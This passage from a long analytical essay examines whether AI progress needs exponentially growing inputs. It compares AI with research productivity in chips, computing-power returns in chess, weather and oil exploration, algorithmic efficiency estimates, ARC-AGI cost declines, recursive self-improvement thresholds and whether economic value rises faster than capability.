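Two newer studies use confidential Census Bureau records to question the decline itself. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked the records of American companies to their patents and found that patents per dollar of research had risen since 1977. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies, which may be why earlier studies found a decline. According to Asterisk, the ratio rose by about 50% for the average company, though with enough variation that it might not be a real increase. Asterisk also reports a threefold rise in breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This rise makes it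 hard to argue, along Rescher's lines, that companies have kept up their patent count only by patenting more trivial ideas.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a company's patents respond when it changes its research spending. The exponent rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s, so a tenfold increase in spending went with about 1.8 times the patents in the earlier period and 3 times in the later one. By this measure, returns still diminish, but less sharply than before.

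Yet total research spending by the same companies tripled while the growth of sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Fort and colleagues find that patents are still as strongly associated with higher growth as they used to be, but that other influences now hold growth back more. Asterisk's explanation is that productive companies no longer take customers from unproductive ones as readily. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer another explanation in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They find that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s, and infer that companies now make each other's products obsolete sooner. Research could then pay well for each company while adding less to the economy. They also argue that if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for private companies, managers would have noticed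 and spent less.

These studies make it doubtful that a shortage of ideas explains slow economic growth. They weaken the result for chips much less, because a transistor count doesn't depend on whether a good company wins customers. The research needed to keep that count doubling rose many times over.

### Computing power in five fields

Research effort is also only a loose match for AI's training compute, because people generate ideas while processors carry out operations. Other fields that improved by using more computing power are a closer comparison. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five such fields. In each field, performance rose by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing power.

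| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploratory drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

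More detailed weather forecasts require much more computation. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block makes eight times as many. The leading European forecasting centre reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. Forecasters also repeat each forecast with slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results spread, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

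The forecasts also show how growing computing power leads to steady progress. American forecasters' computing power grew about 51% a year. If each tenfold increase cuts the error by a third of a degree, the error should have fallen by 0.06 degrees a year. It actually fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, which is also 0.06 degrees a year. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, so small improvements can be worth a large computing bill.

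The returns were also predictable enough to use in planning. When IBM's engineers worked out what hardware they would need to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, they assumed 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the table. As with Hex, the returns look better when one measures playing strength directly, because a gain of 242 Elo points quadruples a program's odds against any given opponent.

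The last column is less informative than it looks because computing power and algorithms both improved year after year, so a regression on computing power alone also attributes gains from better algorithms to computing power. Thompson and colleagues mention a test in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 computer, would have matched Kasparov several years before IBM's supercomputer did. Better algorithms must therefore account for much more than the 12% that computing power leaves unexplained. Thompson and colleagues base their case for cause and effect mainly on engineers' experiments, such as running the same forecast for longer. These experiments show that computing power helps, but they don't separate its contribution from that of algorithms.

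Two of the rows also rest on weak data. Only five of about 200 papers on protein prediction reported enough for Thompson and colleagues to estimate the computing power used. For oil exploration, they say the effect differs substantially between companies but give figures only for BP. They left out ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its records looked unreliable.

BP's figure is also hard to believe. The company's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points. Thompson and colleagues offset this with an estimate that using up the easier sites lowered the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over 21 years. The effects of two trends that both run steadily for two decades are hard to separate, so neither estimate is reliable. It is still plausible that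 BP needed more computing power to offset the growing difficulty of drilling. If both estimates were right, it would have needed to double its computing power every year just to keep finding oil as often as before.

### How fast the inputs grew

Fast-growing inputs are common, but the inputs to AI have grown much faster than those to the other technologies. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for frontier language models alongside the earlier cases.

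| Input | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort needed to keep US growth steady | 5% | 43 years |
| Research effort on chips | 7% | 34 years |
| Computing power for chess | 38% | 7 years |
| Computing power for weather forecasts | 51% | 6 years |
| Computing power for oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 4 years |
| Computing power for Go | 95% | 3 years |
| Cost of training a frontier AI model | 250% | 22 months |
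| Compute for training a frontier AI model | 400% | 17 months |

Protein prediction would come between Go and AI, at 145% a year, but with five data points that figure means little.

The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. AI developers increase their training compute by the same factor in about 22 months, and their spending on a training run in about 28 months. The history of chips is therefore good evidence only that an industry can keep increasing its inputs by a few percent a year for decades. If AI compute grew as slowly as the chip industry's research effort did, the logarithmic formula implies that the yearly gain from added compute would be about a twenty-fourth of what it is now.

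Weather forecasting is a better precedent for the defenders, because its computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. That is about twelve tenfold increases, compared with four for AI training compute since 2020. But forecasters got most of their growth from cheaper chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate from the prices of chess machines that the cost of computing improved by about 48% a year, in line with Moore's law. If the same was true for weather computers, their budgets hardly had to grow. The performance per dollar of AI chips has lately improved at about the same rate, 49% a year, but that accounts for only a quarter of the growth in AI compute, measured in factors of ten. Most of the rest comes from higher spending.

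Like Dettmers, Thompson and colleagues expected progress to slow once Moore's law stopped holding down the cost of additional computing power. AI developers have so far paid the higher cost. In particle physics, a government refused to pay, and progress slowed. The collision energy of the largest proton colliders rose 29-fold between 1971 and 1987. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a much larger collider after its estimated cost passed $10 billion, and the record energy rose less than 8-fold in the 35 years after 1987.

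In computer chess, by contrast, spending on hardware for the best programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Kasparov played IBM's machine, and then fell. The programs kept improving because chips got cheaper and algorithms got better, and by 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached.

AI is more exposed than the chip industry to a halt in the growth of its inputs, because training compute doesn't accumulate the way research does. In Jones's formula, a constant number of researchers still improves technology each year, though more slowly. A developer who spends the same compute on the same method and data next year will get much the same model, so any further gain has to come from better methods or data. Better methods do accumulate, so the closest parallel in AI to the chip industry's researchers is the effort to find them.

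## Efficiency gains in AI and the effort that produces them

If compute stopped growing, the size of the slowdown in AI progress would depend on how fast methods improve and whether they would keep improving.

### How researchers measure efficiency

*Effective compute* is actual compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, the factor is 3, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method.

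Nobody can observe efficiency gains directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to estimate them. Researchers can pick a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. But few models are near any one level, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Alternatively, researchers can fit a formula to many models at once and attribute to efficiency whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. This usually requires the false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date.

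The older estimates agree closely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold. Newer estimates, which include gains from post-training, are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI article, is now about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

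A tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with how little the models' design has changed. At that rate, efficiency should have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate additional text to teach particular skills.

Some of these savings are available only to developers catching up with existing models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A high rate of catch-up progress can therefore overstate how much the compute needed to surpass the best existing model has fallen.

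### Whether better methods change the shape of the curve

Ord objects that efficiency gains reduce the inputs needed for every result by a constant factor without changing the shape of the curve. The 2024 paper supports this. Allowing the scaling law's exponents to change over time produced only tiny fitted changes and hardly improved the model's predictions.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) experimentally compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it began to replace in 2017. They also removed the transformer's later improvements one at a time. Most of these had cut the compute required by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a small modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

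They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times. The transformer's exponent was 0.093, so getting from 3.4 to 2.5 took it about 27 times the compute. The LSTM therefore needed 27 × 29/7.9, or about 100 times, which implies an exponent of about 0.067. At these rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 30,000 times the compute with an LSTM and 1,700 times with a transformer. (Both are well above the Chinchilla figures, which come from different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens.)

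Ord's objection fails for the transformer, the largest advance of the period, because it made the curve steeper, as did alpha-beta pruning, Ord's own example of a worthwhile improvement. The objection does hold for much of what came later, because removing four post-2017 improvements together barely changed the exponent.

Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, and better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times as large.

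If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, critics have a better argument than Ord's. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so developers needed growing compute to benefit from it. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of transformer every year with more and more compute. The transformer's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a basic transformer. The developer has invented nothing, and the apparent progress would end if its compute stopped growing.

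*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. The next table shows how much the rate matters. It uses the logarithmic formula with Amodei's illustrative 20 points per tenfold increase, and compute that grows fivefold a year until that growth stops.

| Efficiency gain per year | Points per year while compute grows | Points per year after it stops |
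|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 18 | 4 |
| 3 times | 24 | 10 |
| 10 times | 34 | 20 |

If compute stopped growing, progress would fall by more than three quarters in the first row and by about 40% in the last. Recent experience is some evidence against the first row's estimate. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason.

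### How many doublings progress would need

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, works out how fast efficiency must rise if developers' physical resources stay constant. Suppose efficiency doubles *γ* times a year and loss falls with compute at exponent *κ*. After *t* years, the loss as a fraction of its starting value is

*R*(*t*) = (1 + (2^(*γt*) − 1)/(*γ* ln 2))^(−*κ*)

The expression in the outer brackets is total compute so far, in multiples of the starting amount. In Lu's example, the loss has to fall from 1.0 to 0.68, where the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%. With *κ* = 0.048, this takes 0.68^(−1/0.048), or about 3,000, times the starting compute. The last column repeats the calculation with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, and the same improvement takes only 12 times the starting compute.

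| Efficiency doubles | Years needed, exponent 0.048 | Years needed, exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 3,000 | 11 |
| every two years | 20 | 4.5 |
| every year | 11 | 3.1 |
| every six months | 6 | 2.0 |

The 2025 paper applies the formula to total loss, including its irreducible floor. Lu's 2026 paper corrects this by applying the formula only to the reducible loss, where the larger exponent belongs. This makes the task look much less daunting. Even so, the estimate in the first row is generous, because the formula adds up compute over the years as if it all went into one continuous training run.

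Lu concludes that repeated doublings of efficiency are "not optional". That is true with a fixed budget, but spending on training runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and while that growth lasts, it can make up for slower gains.

Lu also converts measured gains into doublings per year. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is 0.75 doublings a year. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024, equivalent to 4.1 doublings a year. The price of using a given capability can evidently fall much faster than the cost of training.

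### What happened to the cost of o3's score

Ord's forecast for o3 assumed that the two would fall at similar rates. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC-AGI test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3 had solved 87.5% of a private set. The model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize now estimates that this cost $4,560 a puzzle, whereas people had charged about $5.

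Ord's essay for Forethought on log-x charts, published the next month, put the costs at about $3,000 for o3 and $3 for a person. Better algorithms were cutting the compute required threefold a year, and the price of compute was falling 1.4-fold a year, so costs should fall about fourfold a year. Since 4⁵ is 1,024, closing the 1,000-fold gap would take about five years. On this reading, OpenAI had given an early demonstration of what would be affordable in 2030, and people who saw three months of progress from o1 to o3 were misreading the chart. Ord's best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human-level cost in less than six years, but he warned that efficiency in running models might improve faster or slower than efficiency in training them.

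Less than a year and a half later, around the beginning of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 88.0% on its low-effort setting for 67 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
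| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |

The price of o3's score fell about 6,800-fold in 17 months. At the rate Ord assumed, it would still have been about $600.

The 6,800-fold figure exaggerates the general gain in efficiency, because o3 used 172 times the compute for its last 12 points. Compared with the six-attempt result, the price fell 39-fold while the score rose by 12 points. That price drop is still at least 12-fold a year, three times Ord's rate. These are also list prices, and because OpenAI never sold the preview, ARC Prize used the price of a later model. Developers may have prepared specifically for this kind of puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and its competitors then had another year and a half to practise. The price of solving these puzzles has probably fallen faster than the price of most other tasks.

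The forecast was nonetheless wrong by a wide margin, and the saving soon spread to small models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, at 87.5%, the same score as o3. By November several leading models had reached 98.5%.

The table still shows the shape Ord worried about, since the last 4.5 points for Opus 4.8 required 3.5 times as much spending. But the curve has shifted so far toward lower costs that every point on it costs less than half of what a person charges. A large enough shift can determine whether a system is worth using, even if the curve keeps its shape.

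### What efficiency gains cost to produce

These gains come from research effort, which has also grown very fast. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply to AI the idea production function that Jones devised for the whole economy. Their measure of research effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI models that help with the research. They cite estimates that the leading developers' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They assume that total research effort triples every year.

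If research effort and efficiency both triple each year, each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of effort. In the chip industry, each doubling of the transistor count took only about 15% more researchers. AI's efficiency gains therefore don't remove the need for exponentially rising inputs, because they have depended on exponentially rising research effort. By Jones's formula, if that effort stopped growing, the growth rate of efficiency would halve in about 11 months, assuming that twice the effort finds improvements twice as fast. If efficiency rose tenfold each year while effort tripled, each doubling of efficiency would still take about 40% more effort.

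AI models now supply some of that effort. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Evidence from outside the companies is more modest. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* finds that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2% a year earlier.

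If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could in principle accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency)

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The first is about 1 if efficiency and effort both triple every year. The third uses Epoch AI's capability index, on which a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 15 points. To keep the loop going, a 15-point gain must increase research effort tenfold, or roughly 15% per point.

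The current figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises research effort only 3.7-fold, so each round of improvement is smaller than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also expect the gain per point to be rising.

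The conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. The calculation uses the older figure of threefold a year. With Ho's tenfold figure, the first elasticity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the calculated 9%. That isn't good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, since both numbers could be far too high.

### Whether experiments hold back automated research

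AI researchers would also have to test their ideas, and that takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Small experiments are often not enough. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small experiments can also understate an idea's value. According to measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, a developer who compared transformers with LSTMs only in tiny runs would have missed most of the transformer's advantage.

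How much additional AI researchers would increase research effort depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and experimental compute. A hundred times as many AI researchers would then produce ten times the effort on the same chips. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, they would produce no more than before. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to measure this, and it was inconclusive. In METR's speedrun test, agents gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars, but the test covered only one problem. Coordination could be another limit, according to a July 2026 report by Epoch AI, because millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work and combine the results.

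Scale-dependent methods make the problem worse. In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that this would happen, which is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling. With a fixed supply of chips, developers would have had more reason to look for methods that suit it, as university researchers already do.

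Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

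## Whether economic value rises faster than capability

A company can justify bills of that size only if better models earn it much more money. Altman expects them to, and the third claim in *Three Observations* is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He gives no measurements for this, but the claim is precise enough to write as a formula.

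### How fast value would have to rise

Value is *convex* if each equal step in capability adds more value than the step before. That isn't enough to pay for scaling, because each equal step also costs more than the one before. Suppose capability is *a* · ln *C*, where *C* is compute and *a* sets how much capability rises each time compute multiplies. Suppose also that value grows exponentially with capability, at a rate *k*. Then

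value = *e*^(*k* · *a* · ln *C*) = *C*^(*ak*)

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so value follows a power law in compute with exponent *ak*. If every unit of compute costs the same, value keeps pace with spending only if *ak* is at least 1. With Amodei's illustrative 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, value would have to double every 6 points to keep pace. If it doubled every 12 points, it would still grow exponentially with capability, but *ak* would be 0.5, and a hundredfold increase in spending would raise value only tenfold.

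A developer with an *ak* of 0.5 can still scale profitably for a while if its early models are worth much more than they cost. In the table, the first model costs $1 million and is worth $10 million. The last column shows a super-exponential case with the same starting values.

| Spending ($ million) | Value if *ak* stays at 0.5 ($ million) | Return on the last dollar | Value if *ak* rises ($ million) |
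|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $5.00 | 10 |
| 10 | 32 | $1.58 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | $1.00 | 78 |
| 100 | 100 | $0.50 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 316 | $0.16 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | $0.05 | 40,000 |

With *ak* fixed at 0.5, total value only equals cost after two tenfold increases. The developer should have stopped well before that, at 25 times the starting budget, where an extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar. More generally, if value starts at *R* times cost and *ak* is below 1, the last profitable dollar comes when spending has grown by a factor of

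(*ak* · *R*)^(1/(1 − *ak*))

For *R* = 10 and *ak* = 0.5, that is 5², or 25. If the first model were worth 100 times its cost, the result would be 50², or 2,500. So scaling can continue for a long time even with a low exponent if the starting surplus is large.

Super-exponential value avoids the limit because *k* rises with capability. In the last column, *ak* starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in spending. Value drops from 10 times cost to about 2.4 times, then recovers, and every additional dollar returns more than two dollars of value. But the rise has to come soon enough. If *ak* rose half as fast, value would fall below cost once spending had grown about 580-fold and would not exceed it again until spending had grown 17-million-fold, which is longer than any investor could wait.

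Efficiency gains make the condition look easier to meet than it is. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year and its compute fivefold. If better methods add another factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold. With *ak* at 0.5, value would then grow 3.9-fold a year, slightly faster than spending. But cheaper chips and better methods would have doubled value even on a constant budget, and the extra spending accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.9. Anyone who compared only the growth in value and spending would put *ak* at about 1.1 instead of 0.5.

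### Reasons for value to accelerate

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production processes in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. He named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has *n* tasks and a worker does each one properly with probability *q*, the job is worth *q*^*n* of its full value on average. For a job of 100 tasks, raising *q* from 95% to 99% raises expected value from 0.6% of full value to 37%, about 60-fold. Raising *q* further to 99.9% brings it to 90%. Value is therefore convex over part of the range and then flattens as little is left to gain, unless customers have longer jobs to hand over.

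There may be a similar jump when employers can stop supervising. Suppose an agent costs 3% of a person's wage and succeeds 95% of the time, and checking its work takes a person a fifth as long as doing the job. Including the cost of redoing failures, the employer pays 28% of what a person would cost. If the agent reached 99% and the employer accepted occasional failures instead of checking for them, the cost would drop to 3%. Four points of reliability would then make the work nine times cheaper. Altman has something like this in mind when imagining an agent that can do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do, and then a million copies of it. But Altman adds that such an agent would need a lot of human supervision, and the price can't fall this far until that is no longer true.

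Employers can't simply accept expensive mistakes. If each success earns $1 and each failure costs $100, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time loses a cent per task on average, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time earns 90 cents. The next tenfold cut in errors adds only 9 cents. Total value across many jobs could still accelerate steadily if agents become profitable at different success rates in different jobs, as long as each improvement makes more jobs profitable than the last one did.

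Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars explains how a slightly better product can earn far more than its rivals. Rosen argued that small differences in talent lead to huge differences in income when one performer can serve the whole market and several mediocre performances can't replace an excellent one. A recording can serve a whole market, and so can an AI model, to the extent that its developer has chips to run the copies. Fogelson and colleagues discuss the extreme case, a contract that goes to whichever model does best. The frontier developer could win every such contract even as cheap models approached its performance.

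This argument concerns how developers divide revenue, though, and explains little about the size of the total. If two rivals each spend ten times as much and their ranking stays the same, neither has gained anything from its rank. Both may still have had to spend the money, because a company that held back would have lost its customers. Rosen's theory could therefore explain why spending continues even when an extra dollar adds less than a dollar of value to the world.

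AI that speeds up research could make value rise faster than any of these, because part of each model's value would be the better models it helps to create. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus, concludes that building such AI is Anthropic's core business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. But the return depends on a feedback loop that nobody has yet shown to be self-sustaining.

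### Reasons for value to lag

In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West pointed out that METR's time horizon seems to imply much slower growth in value. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, so it can't justify more than twice the compute. With an exponent of about 0.6 between training compute and time horizon, ten times the compute makes each task worth only four times as much. For *ak* to reach 1, each doubling of task length would have to raise the value about 3.2-fold.

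West thought the constant wage an implausible simplification, and it probably is. A developer pays for training once and can then sell any number of tasks, so its revenue depends on how much additional work customers hand over as well as the price of each task. A model limited to five-minute tasks can do a few pieces of most jobs, while one that can work for a week might replace a contractor. But longer tasks don't necessarily pay more per hour, and an employer who already has workers to do them won't pay more than those workers cost.

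Economists have a broader objection, also based on Kremer's formula, that tasks AI can't do become weak links and limit the value of everything it does well. If a job has ten tasks, each with a 90% chance of going well, the whole job succeeds 35% of the time. Making one task perfect raises this only to 39%. In *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones, the economist behind the idea production function, gives the example of a desktop computer, which has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but whose user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

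Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model of the American economy. They assume that more of one task is a poor substitute for too little of another. A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. AI takes over a share *s* of the work at no cost, and people move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

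1 / (1 − *s*)

| Share of work AI does for free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If AI perfected software, and software were 2% of the economy, everyone would be about 2% richer. But the formula is convex, so output rises faster as AI automates more of the economy. Going from 90% to 95% automated doubles output, as does going from zero to 50%. Weak links therefore delay the acceleration but don't rule it out. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also argues that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. This delay is a serious problem for developers, because they have to pay for their training runs now.

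Jones and Tonetti base their model on growth since the 1950s and find that, task by task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a conversation with the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation. The forecasts vary widely with the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which extends the pace of Moore's law to everything, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls even that too slow and expects at least 30%, on the view that automation will come earlier.

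Other economists find that growth can explode despite the weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which innovations in one field help others, and growth can explode if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The dispute is therefore largely about the speed of automation, and data from the last seventy years can't settle it if AI automates tasks differently from earlier machines.

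Many jobs also need only adequate skill. A company that sorts invoices gains nothing from a model's ability to prove theorems. Cheap models eventually catch up on any task with a maximum score, and customers have noticed the price difference. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models in one month.

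When rivals sell similar models, customers keep most of the value, which is good for the world but undermines the case for investment. Altman also expects customers to keep most of the value. He writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people seldom think about transistor companies. If the developer in the first table, with *ak* at 0.5, collects a fifth of the value it creates, its first $1 million model brings in $2 million, but the next dollar of spending brings in only a dollar. The developer therefore has no reason to expand, even though the world as a whole would gain from a budget 25 times as large.

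### Experiments on compute and productivity

Two experiments have measured how a model's training compute affects the people who use it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI, and had them translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They earned a bonus for work that experienced translators graded highly. On average, access to a model cut the time per text from 601 seconds to 414. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1%.

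A 16.1% gain for ten times the compute corresponds to an exponent of 0.065, far below 1. This understates how fast the model's contribution grows, because translators would produce most of their output without it. Time saved is a better measure. If a task that takes 414 seconds with the model becomes 12.3% quicker, the time saved over working unaided rises from 187 seconds to 238, or by 27%, which gives an exponent of about 0.10. By this measure, a tenfold increase in compute is a good investment only if the savings are already worth many times what the model costs.

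Slower translators also benefited much more. Those who had been slower than the median in a test without AI saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase in compute, while faster ones saved 4.9%. This would be expected if better models help people reach a fixed standard but can do little to help them beyond it.

In a second paper a year later, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks that took about 26 minutes. Participants finished 8% faster with each year of progress in the models. Merali attributes 56% of this to compute and the rest to better methods, but the split is unreliable. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 6% cut in time, and a difference that large would appear about three times in ten even if compute had no effect. On tasks that required several steps with other software,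 the yearly improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

Merali also had graders judge the quality of what the models produced alone on the analytical tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored over 6. People without AI averaged 3.5, while people with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. The people using AI improved weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

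So a better model didn't improve the finished report's quality as long as a person made the final decisions. Jones and Tonetti could cite this as a weak link. It also fits the argument for thresholds, since an employer who used the best model's answers directly would get the whole improvement at once and save the person's time. The experiments couldn't measure that kind of gain. They used short tasks and simple chatbots, while much of the value Altman expects would come from work lasting days.

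Merali extrapolates the results to a gain in American productivity of about 20% over ten years, but the inputs don't support a figure that high. Merali takes 19.9% of tasks to be open to AI and labour to be 57% of their cost, so that work makes up 11.3% of all costs. Even if AI did all of it for free, the weak-link formula gives a gain of 13%. With the 175% rise in workers' productivity that Merali projects, the gain is about 8%, unless the economy shifts towards the tasks that become cheap. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, 8% is $2.4 trillion a year. AI can therefore be worth a great deal in total even if the exponent is small, which is why the starting surplus matters so much in the formula for the last profitable dollar.

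### Compute and revenue at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief published figures that seemed to show value growing exactly as fast as compute. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) compares the company's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of electrical power, with its *annualized revenue*, the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a year.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
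|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
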